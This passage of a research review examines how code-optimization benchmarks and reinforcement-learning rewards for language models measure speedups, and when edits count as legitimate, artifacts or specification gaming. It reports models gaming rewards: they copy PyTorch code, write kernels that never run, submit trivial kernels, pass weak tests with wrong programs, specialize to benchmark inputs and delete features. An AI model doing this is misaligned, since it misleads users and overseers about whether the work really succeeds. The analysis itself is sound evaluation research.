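In one case, the model wrote a kernel for a simple sum and left everything else to PyTorch. That kernel took up only 0.014% of the GPU's running time, so even making it instant would not have noticeably sped up the program. In a better program, which combined several steps into one, the model's kernels took up 86.15% of the GPU's running time.

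The researchers added this share to the reward. They also dropped programs from training if their new kernels took up less than 30% of the running time. More programs then reached a 1.2× speedup. On the middle level of KernelBench, a standard test of this task, their smaller model reached 1.2× on 20.0% of attempts, up from 5.6% before reinforcement learning. *daVinci-kernel* (2026) later used the same kind of reward.

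Above the 3× cap, this measure could give a slower kernel a higher score, because the kernel takes up a larger share of the time and the extra speedup no longer counts. Up to the cap, slowing a kernel down lowers its score, because the loss in speedup outweighs the gain in share. Liu and colleagues say that current models rarely exceed 3× on these tasks.

Other groups limit the influence of large speedups in different ways. Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CUDA Agent*, found that rewarding the speedup directly made training sensitive to outliers and favoured easy kernels, so they switched to fixed steps. A failed program earns −1 and a correct one earns 1. A correct program earns 2 if it is more than 5% faster than ordinary PyTorch, and 3 if it is also more than 5% faster than PyTorch's own compiler, torch.compile.

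*AMDKernelVault* (2026) gives 0.4 for a program that compiles, another 1.0 if it is correct, and a speed bonus of 0.375 × (log₂ speedup)², which is capped at 1.5, the value for a 4× speedup. Squaring the logarithm makes small speedups worth very little. *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) rewards the logarithm of the speedup, capped at 16×, and penalises wrong outputs and failed compilation.

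The table below shows the average reward for the invented rewrite and I/O edit under four of these schemes. It assumes that every program compiles and that both successful edits beat both of PyTorch's modes.

| Reward | Rewrite (30% chance of 20×) | Small edit (95% chance of 1.4×) |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup, 0 for failure (Ramasubramanian and colleagues) | 6.00 | 1.33 |
| 1 + speedup, capped at 3× (Liu and colleagues) | 1.20 | 2.28 |
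| Fixed steps (Dai and colleagues) | 0.20 | 2.80 |
| Squared log, capped at 4× (*AMDKernelVault*) | 1.15 | 1.43 |

The three rewards with a cap or fixed steps all favour the small, reliable edit. The uncapped reward strongly favours the rewrite, but it is also the reward under which standard training ended in copying. A high average reward for an edit doesn't help if the model almost never produces that edit.

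A model rewarded in fixed steps can still make large gains. After training, Dai and colleagues' agent beat torch.compile on 96.8% of KernelBench tasks, with a geometric mean speedup of 2.11×. It could test and revise its code for up to 200 turns, so an ambitious edit was less likely to fail than it would be in a single attempt.

### What equivalence checks let through

Equivalence checks are meant to reject programs that are fast because they are wrong. Such programs were common in the 2024 study by Waghjale and colleagues, who call the edits that produce them "spurious optimizations". When given two examples of faster code, DeepSeekCoder had the highest average speedup of the six models, 2.26×, but only 35% of its programs passed the tests. GPT-4o had an average speedup of 1.62×, and 66% of its programs passed.

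A test suite is less likely to catch a wrong program that fails on few inputs. Suppose a program gives a wrong answer on 1% of inputs, and the tests are random and independent. Five tests, the number that Dai and colleagues use for each kernel, would catch it about 5% of the time. About 100 tests, as for a typical PIE problem, would catch it 63% of the time.

A mathematical proof of equivalence would cover every legal input, so it would rule out arrays that are too small and searches that start in the wrong place. It would not show how the faster program saves time. It would still accept a faster input reader, a compiler flag, a safe cache or a fast path for the input the benchmark uses most, because none of these changes the output.

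A model being trained to write GPU kernels can pass every test by copying the PyTorch code. Some models wrote a kernel, as the task required, but never called it. Liu and colleagues built a checker that records which kernels run and rejects a program if none of them do. Without this checker, the model stopped improving after about 50 training steps. The checker can't prevent lazy optimization, where a model writes only a trivial kernel, because that kernel does run.

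### Remedies and their costs

The most direct way to stop I/O edits from affecting a score is to give every program the same fast input reader. The test can also pass the data straight to a function. For an existing collection of contest programs, someone would first have to separate the reading from the computing in each one. Chambon and colleagues found that their speed-trained models often removed the class wrappers that function tests rely on, because the wrappers take time to run, so the researchers had to test whole programs instead.

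A benchmark can easily fix the compiler flags, but this only works if it also rejects or standardizes settings inside the source file. These restrictions exclude choosing flags and settings, a legitimate skill that PERFOPT-Bench's SQLite task tests.

A stronger baseline removes gains that a user could get without the model. Liu and colleagues first compared kernels with ordinary PyTorch and then with torch.compile. These are the shares of attempts on KernelBench's middle level that were at least 1.2 times as fast:

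| Model | Compared with ordinary PyTorch | Compared with torch.compile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28.6% | 3.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26.7% | 3.0% |
| Dr. Kernel-14B | 25.6% | 1.9% |

Most of the apparent successes disappear, which is useful in a benchmark but can be a problem in training. If every attempt at a task earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from it. In one of Chambon and colleagues' runs, this happened with 40–50% of problems early in training. *RLPF* (2026) tries to avoid this by measuring speed against both a simple baseline and an expert's program, and adding a small bonus for beating each.

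Larger inputs make differences between algorithms easier to measure. Chambon and colleagues had a language model write ten input generators for each problem, which produced 352,740 new speed tests. The new tests raised the share of problems on which human solutions differed enough in speed to be useful from at most 3.8% to 48.2%. Training with the extra tests took about 25% longer. *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation* (2025) also finds that inputs chosen to separate algorithms with different growth rates lead to faster programs, but warns that they may reduce correctness.

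I/O edits keep their advantage on larger inputs. If a program reads n numbers and then does a fixed amount of work on each, reading takes about the same share of the time whatever n is. This may be one reason the model in Chambon and colleagues' study still learned so many I/O edits.

Hidden inputs help with the separate problem of edits tailored to the visible tests. Cui and colleagues argue that an optimization should keep most of its benefit when equivalent data replaces the benchmark's own. Someone has to create that data, and it must differ from the visible tests in ways that would expose such edits.

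Counting the instructions a program executes avoids most timing noise, so a small gain shows up in a single run. But a program can spend longer waiting for memory without executing more instructions, so the count misses most of the benefit of a better memory layout. It also gives a slow division the same weight as a fast addition. And it doesn't separate constant-factor tricks from algorithmic gains, since a faster input reader and a better algorithm can both lower the count.

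Fitting a curve to running times at many input sizes, as in the scaling test, comes closest to measuring algorithmic gains directly, but Chambon and colleagues note that it can take too much computation to repeat for every program during training. *CoRe-Code* (2026) already rewards a program for approaching a target growth rate in memory use, but only if the program passes all the tests. A score based only on growth rates would give no credit for constant-factor gains like those in openTSNE, and could reward an algorithm that is slower on every input people use.

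Researchers can also keep the ordinary score and report the gains by type. Publishing the median and the full distribution next to the mean takes almost no extra work. Labelling the edits takes more and leaves some cases unclear, as with the 50 problems that GPT-OSS couldn't classify. Chambon and colleagues suggest making the training reward itself "algorithm-aware". The judge's mistakes would then affect the reward, and a model could learn to write code that the judge labels a better algorithm but that runs no faster on large inputs.

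## Legitimate optimization, benchmark artifact or specification gaming

Whether an edit should count is a separate question from how to label it. Switching from cin to scanf makes a contest program faster for everyone who runs it, but may disappoint a researcher who hoped for a better algorithm. People call such an edit legitimate optimization, a benchmark artifact or specification gaming, depending on the case. A benchmark artifact is a measured gain caused by the measurement set-up that wouldn't appear in ordinary use.

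### Literal and intended goals

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one example, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised that face without stacking anything.

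The intended outcome is obvious there. In code optimization, usually only the literal goal is clear: pass the tests in less time. The person who set the task may have wanted any of these:

- a program that does one particular job faster
- a library that runs faster for all its users
- evidence that a model can find better algorithms

A faster input reader achieves the first goal if the job involves a lot of reading, but does nothing for the last. Anyone who calls the edit gaming therefore has to say which goal it missed and why they think that goal was the intended one.

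The definition of specification gaming doesn't depend on motive. Krakovna and colleagues attribute such behaviour to a badly specified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm. A model can therefore game a benchmark without intending to deceive, because training rewarded that kind of edit.

Krakovna and colleagues also point out that a loophole can be good news. If researchers only want to know whether an algorithm can reach whatever objective they give it, an unexpected solution shows that it can. Such a solution is a problem when they need the blocks stacked. Krakovna and colleagues place the flipped block at one end of a spectrum and Move 37, a surprising and pivotal move by the Go program AlphaGo against Lee Sedol, at the other. They know of no objective way to separate the good surprises from the bad ones.

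### Formal definitions of reward hacking

Researchers in reinforcement learning often call the problem reward hacking. They distinguish the proxy reward, which the system optimizes, from the true reward, which measures what the designer wants. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of rewards hackable if there are two possible behaviours, A and B, such that:

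proxy(A) < proxy(B) and true(A) > true(B)

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values all three rooms equally but rewards the robot only for the attic. Cleaning the attic then earns 1 and cleaning the other two rooms earns 0, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. If the owner rewards the robot for both the attic and the bedroom, the reward is no longer hackable. The robot may still neglect the kitchen, but it never earns more for a worse result than for a better one.

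To apply this to code, suppose a researcher scores programs by speedup but really wants lower growth rates. These figures are invented:

| Program | Speedup on the tests | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0× | O(n²) |
| Faster input reader | 1.4× | O(n²) |
| Better algorithm | 1.2× | O(n log n) |

Replacing the original program with the faster reader raises the speedup without changing the growth rate, so the faster reader is no worse than the original, and this comparison doesn't make the score hackable. The score is hackable because the faster reader gets a higher speedup than the better algorithm, which the researcher would prefer.

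Skalse and colleagues proved that nearly all pairs of reward functions are hackable, meaning that raising one can lower the other, once a system may act at random. The only exceptions are pairs that rank all behaviours identically and pairs in which one reward never varies. So it is unsurprising that speedup can improve while algorithmic quality gets worse, and this possibility alone doesn't make any particular edit a hack.

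*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) adds a threshold: optimizing a reasonable proxy counts as reward hacking if the true reward falls below the level achieved by a base policy. The base policy is how a system behaves before anyone optimizes the proxy, and a reasonable proxy correlates with the true reward under that behaviour. In one of the paper's simulations, average speed was a reasonable proxy for short commutes when cars drove as people normally do, but training some of the cars to maximize average speed made commutes longer overall.

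By this definition, a mediocre result isn't reward hacking. Suppose a model finds a better algorithm for 10% of programs, and a researcher who cares only about that share trains it on speedup. The model has hacked the reward if the share falls to 4% while the average speedup rises, but not if the share rises to 12%, no matter how many input readers it also replaces.

The definition also requires the correlation to exist. If most of the model's speedups already came from faster input and output, speedup may never have been a reasonable proxy for finding better algorithms, and the mistake would be choosing it as the score.

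### Four tests for an edit

These definitions give an answer only after someone has specified the true goal. When the goal is partly unstated, four questions help:

- Correctness: does the program still behave properly on every valid input?
- Transfer: does the gain survive new inputs and other machines?
- Permission: did the rules of the task allow the change?
- Informed approval: would the person who asked for the speedup still want the edit after learning how it works?

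The answers for the common edits are mostly conditional:

| Edit | Correctness | Transfer | Permission | Informed approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster input reader | Yes, if it accepts the same formats | Yes, if there is enough to read | Usually | Yes for most users, perhaps not for a researcher studying algorithms |
| Redundant -O3 | Yes | There is no gain to keep | If the agent may change the build | Harmless but pointless |
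| -ffast-math | Only within a tolerance, and only if no NaNs occur | Usually | Depends on the error the task allows | Depends on the data |
| Loop unrolling | Yes, if it handles the leftovers | Depends on the compiler and processor | Usually | Yes, if it saves enough to justify longer code |
| Smaller array | Only if the largest valid input fits | Yes | Only within the stated limits | Yes, if it is always large enough |
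| Fast path | Usually | Only for the input it handles | Not if the task asks for general gains | Yes, if that input is common in use |
| Result stored between calls | Only if the program notices changed inputs | Only if calls repeat | Depends on the benchmark | Yes, if users repeat calls too |

An edit that makes a program incorrect is a bug, even if it also makes the program faster. If the edit passes because the tests miss the error, it also fits the definition of specification gaming, because the program meets the literal goal but misses an obvious part of the intended one. An example is an array that is too small for some legal inputs, when the tests don't include those inputs.

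If an edit is correct but its speedup doesn't carry over outside the benchmark, the gain is probably a benchmark artifact. The clearest example is storing a result in one timed run and reusing it in the next, though this speedup is real if users also repeat the same call.

Whether a benchmark permits an edit is separate from whether the edit is useful. A benchmark may fix the compiler flags to compare only source code. A pragma that changes those flags then breaks the rules, even if every user would benefit from it. An edit can also be permitted but useless, such as requesting -O3 when it is already set.

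Asking whether the requester would approve an optimization if they understood its effects catches problems that the written rules leave out. Suppose a model makes a data analysis three times as fast with -ffast-math. Someone whose data is complete might be happy with that. A hospital that marks missing measurements with NaN would probably reject it after learning that the compiler may delete the code that checks for NaN. The test's weakness is that it relies on an honest and complete explanation, and on a requester who can understand it.

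### SPEC and the Intel compiler

Computer makers faced the same questions long before language models could edit code. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation, or SPEC, publishes benchmarks that companies use to compare processors. The company running the test chooses the compiler and its flags, but with few exceptions it can't modify the benchmark programs. It therefore has an incentive to use a compiler that optimizes those programs especially well.

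For its CPU 2017 benchmark, SPEC accepted only optimizations that also improve performance for a class of programs larger than the benchmark's own. SPEC conceded that it is "sometimes hard to draw an exact line" between a sound optimization that also helps the benchmark and one aimed only at the benchmark.

In February 2024, SPEC applied this rule to published results from an Intel compiler. ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024) reports that SPEC added a note to well over 2,000 results, and TechSpot's *Intel appears to have pulled a fast one on benchmark tests* puts the number at around 2,600. According to the note, the compiler used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to make a change with narrow applicability. The change sped up xalancbmk, one of ten programs in the suite that measures how quickly a machine completes single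 integer tasks.

TechSpot describes the results as invalid, but SPEC's note is milder. SPEC kept the results in its database for historical reference and stopped publishing new ones that use the optimization.

The note appears, for example, on SPEC (2022)'s result page for a Dell server. The server scored 20.5 on xalancbmk and 10.9 overall, which is the geometric mean of its scores on the ten programs. The note doesn't give the size of the gain. If the optimization had doubled the xalancbmk score, the overall score without it would have been about 10.2, or 7% lower.

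The same page lists -O3, -ffast-math and -funroll-loops (which tells the compiler to unroll loops) among the flags for every program. SPEC does not object to these flags, which are ordinary constant-factor tricks that anyone can use on other software. SPEC therefore distinguishes general methods from narrow ones, and even a shallow method can be general.

### The rules for CPU 2026

SPEC retired CPU 2017 on November 17, 2026, after releasing CPU 2026. The new SPEC rules ban what they call a "benchmark special", a method so narrowly tuned to a SPEC program that it wouldn't reasonably apply to independently written, real-world code. They include two objective tests:

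- A method is a benchmark special if it recognizes the benchmark by something like its name or path, if the compiler contains parts of the benchmark's code or data, or if the method depends on information that could only have come from the benchmark.
- A method isn't a benchmark special if it speeds up at least one independently written, real-world piece of code by more than 1.75%. The tester compares the median of ten runs with the method and ten without it.

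If a method meets both tests or neither, SPEC considers less definitive signs, such as whether the conditions that trigger the method are too specific to occur in real programs. SPEC gives loop unrolling as an example of an optimization that applies broadly, even if the best setting varies between programs.

SPEC wrote these rules mainly for compilers and hardware, so they apply to a model's source edits only by analogy. By that analogy, the dictionary that computes "value-17" from "key-17" would clearly break them, because the trick depends on how the benchmark names its data.

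The fast path for writing months in pandas would probably be acceptable. If it makes that formatting ten times as fast, a real program that spends only about 2% of its running time on the formatting would gain 1.75%. A method can therefore meet SPEC's threshold, and so be general enough to be legitimate, but still be too narrow to be worth much. GSO's threshold is much harder to meet, since a patch must nearly match an expert on a whole set of tests.

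By the rough formula for timing noise, ten runs are also too few to confirm a 1.75% improvement unless single runs vary by about 2% or less.

SPEC also scores cautious and aggressive tuning separately. Every published result must include a "base" score, for which all programs in the same language and suite share essentially the same compiler flags. For this score, testers can't use flags that make the compiler assume something it couldn't work out from the code, because the assumption might be false for a legal program. They may use flags that reorder arithmetic, and SPEC typically checks outputs within a tolerance. An optional "peak" score allows separate settings for each program. A code benchmark could similarly report one score for general edits and another for tuning to a known workload.

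### Specialization and exploitation

Adapting a program to its expected workload is an old and accepted technique. In profile-guided optimization, a programmer runs a program on typical inputs and records which parts run most. The compiler then arranges the machine code to favour those parts. The program still gives correct answers on other inputs, though it may gain less speed on them.

In the Dell result, the base and peak settings for one test, based on the GCC compiler, differ only in the use of such a profile. The score rose from 9.21 to 9.70, or about 5%. SPEC allows this for peak scores, but the tester may collect the profile only on a training input that SPEC provides, not on the input used for timing.

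Cui and colleagues use the same technique to explain what went wrong in their audited PERFOPT-Bench cases. An agent that studies a benchmark and specializes its code looks much like a developer who studies a profile. In their view, the difference is that the agent treats the benchmark's inputs, checking procedure or expected outputs as part of the solution, so it solves only that benchmark and not the class of problems the benchmark represents.

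They call the boundary "genuinely case-by-case", because specializing for a fixed workload can be sound engineering. Suppose a company runs one query every night on a table whose columns never change. A program that handles only those columns may be exactly what the company needs, but it would be a poor replacement for a database library with thousands of users. A benchmark's designers have to decide which situation they are testing.

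Cui and colleagues chose general ability and wrote stricter task descriptions. These forbid agents to hard-code workload sizes, random seeds or the order of calls, and state that the final evaluation may use a different benchmark. One rule requires a list to visit its elements one by one. Grouping elements can be a legitimate way to speed up a list, but the agent may not use groups to skip this traversal. Written limits like these make it possible to judge an optimization by whether the agent followed the rules, without arguing about what the designers meant.

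GSO's instructions are less consistent. Shetty and colleagues ask for an improvement "in a generalizable manner", so a fast path that helps only the visible test fails the task both as written and as intended. But they also describe that test as a precise specification of the task, which gives an agent that takes the description literally some reason to optimize for the test.

Hidden tests can't settle such cases alone because, as Shetty and Jain put it, they check what a program does and "don't judge intent". Some patches deleted features to save time, which is hard to defend under any reading of the task. A narrow fast path is more debatable, since the judge has to estimate how often its input occurs in ordinary use.

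### Three positions on shallow edits

The argument is sharpest for edits that are correct but shallow, such as a faster input reader in a contest program.

These edits are easy to defend as legitimate because the benchmark scored running time, the model reduced it, and human programmers make the same changes. PIE's written aim also supports this defense. In the abstract, Shypula and colleagues name "API and algorithm changes" as the high-level optimizations that remain difficult. An API is the set of functions that a library offers to programs, so replacing cin with scanf is arguably an API change.

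The rest of the abstract weakens that defence a little. Shypula and colleagues write that such changes are difficult because they require an understanding of what the code means. Replacing cin with scanf requires very little of that understanding, and a simple rule can find where to do it. Their first example replaces a loop with a formula, and the caption presents this as the kind of optimization that PIE should enable models to make, which also suggests that they had deeper changes in mind.

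Human precedent is also weak evidence that an optimization is legitimate. Human engineers built the Intel compiler, and SPEC still objected to its optimization. Common practice can show that an edit is normal, but a benchmark may be meant to measure something else.

A critic could instead call the gains artifacts, because they depend on the way contest sites run programs. Take the invented program from the attribution example (10 ms of fixed overhead, 40 ms of reading and 50 ms of computing), and suppose a developer moves the computation into a service that already has the data in memory:

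| Edit | Speedup on the contest site | Speedup in the service |
|---|---|---|
| Faster input reader | 1.43× | 1.00× |
| Better algorithm | 1.92× | 5.00× |

In the service, the input reader's gain disappears and the algorithm's gain becomes much larger. The best argument against calling the input reader's gain an artifact is that contest programs are written to run on contest sites, where they have to read text. Anyone who runs the program there saves the 30 ms. Calling this saving an artifact makes sense only if the benchmark is supposed to predict performance somewhere else.

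The criticism fits better when no user could get the speedup, as when a GPU program hides its work from the timer or noise makes one of two identical programs look faster.

The remaining position is that shallow edits are mild specification gaming whenever the benchmark's author wanted better algorithms. Such edits fit the definition by Krakovna and colleagues because they meet the literal goal but not the intended one. The gaming is mild because the program still gives correct answers and does run faster.

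One reply is that an author who wanted better algorithms could have asked for them. A model told to make a program faster cannot know that some speedups will disappoint. The definition by Laidlaw and colleagues also weighs against calling a single edit gaming, because a faster input reader leaves the program's algorithm no worse than before.

This reply is less convincing for training than for a single request. If a model could have learned to find better algorithms but the reward kept steering it towards input readers, the reward's designer has missed out on those algorithms, even though each edit was harmless. Krakovna and colleagues expect correct specifications to matter more as systems improve, because a stronger system can find solutions further from what the designer had in mind. A vague goal that did little harm with weak models may therefore do more harm with stronger ones.

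### Claims about algorithmic skill

In many cases the fault lies in how someone describes the score. The statement that a model made a set of programs 4.55 times as fast on average can be true whatever mix of edits it used, but the timings are no evidence that the model "finds algorithms that are 4.55 times as fast." The wrong description doesn't change what the model did, so it makes little sense to accuse the model of gaming because of it.

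Shypula and colleagues avoid part of this problem in PIE by publishing the mix of edits along with the speedups. Someone who quotes only the 6.86× speedup as a measure of algorithmic ability leaves out that mix.

SPEC requires this kind of disclosure. Under its CPU 2026 rules, testers must describe their methods in enough detail for a knowledgeable user to reproduce the result, and clearly enough for ordinary users to judge whether the methods would help their own applications. SPEC has no independent auditor and assumes that testers are honest, though it encourages peer review.

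The equivalent for a model-written program would be a short description of each important edit, the inputs and settings for which it helps, and any inputs for which it may change the output. A user could then accept a faster input reader, reject -ffast-math, and keep a cache only where requests repeat. A researcher interested in algorithms could exclude the input reader's speedup from the total.
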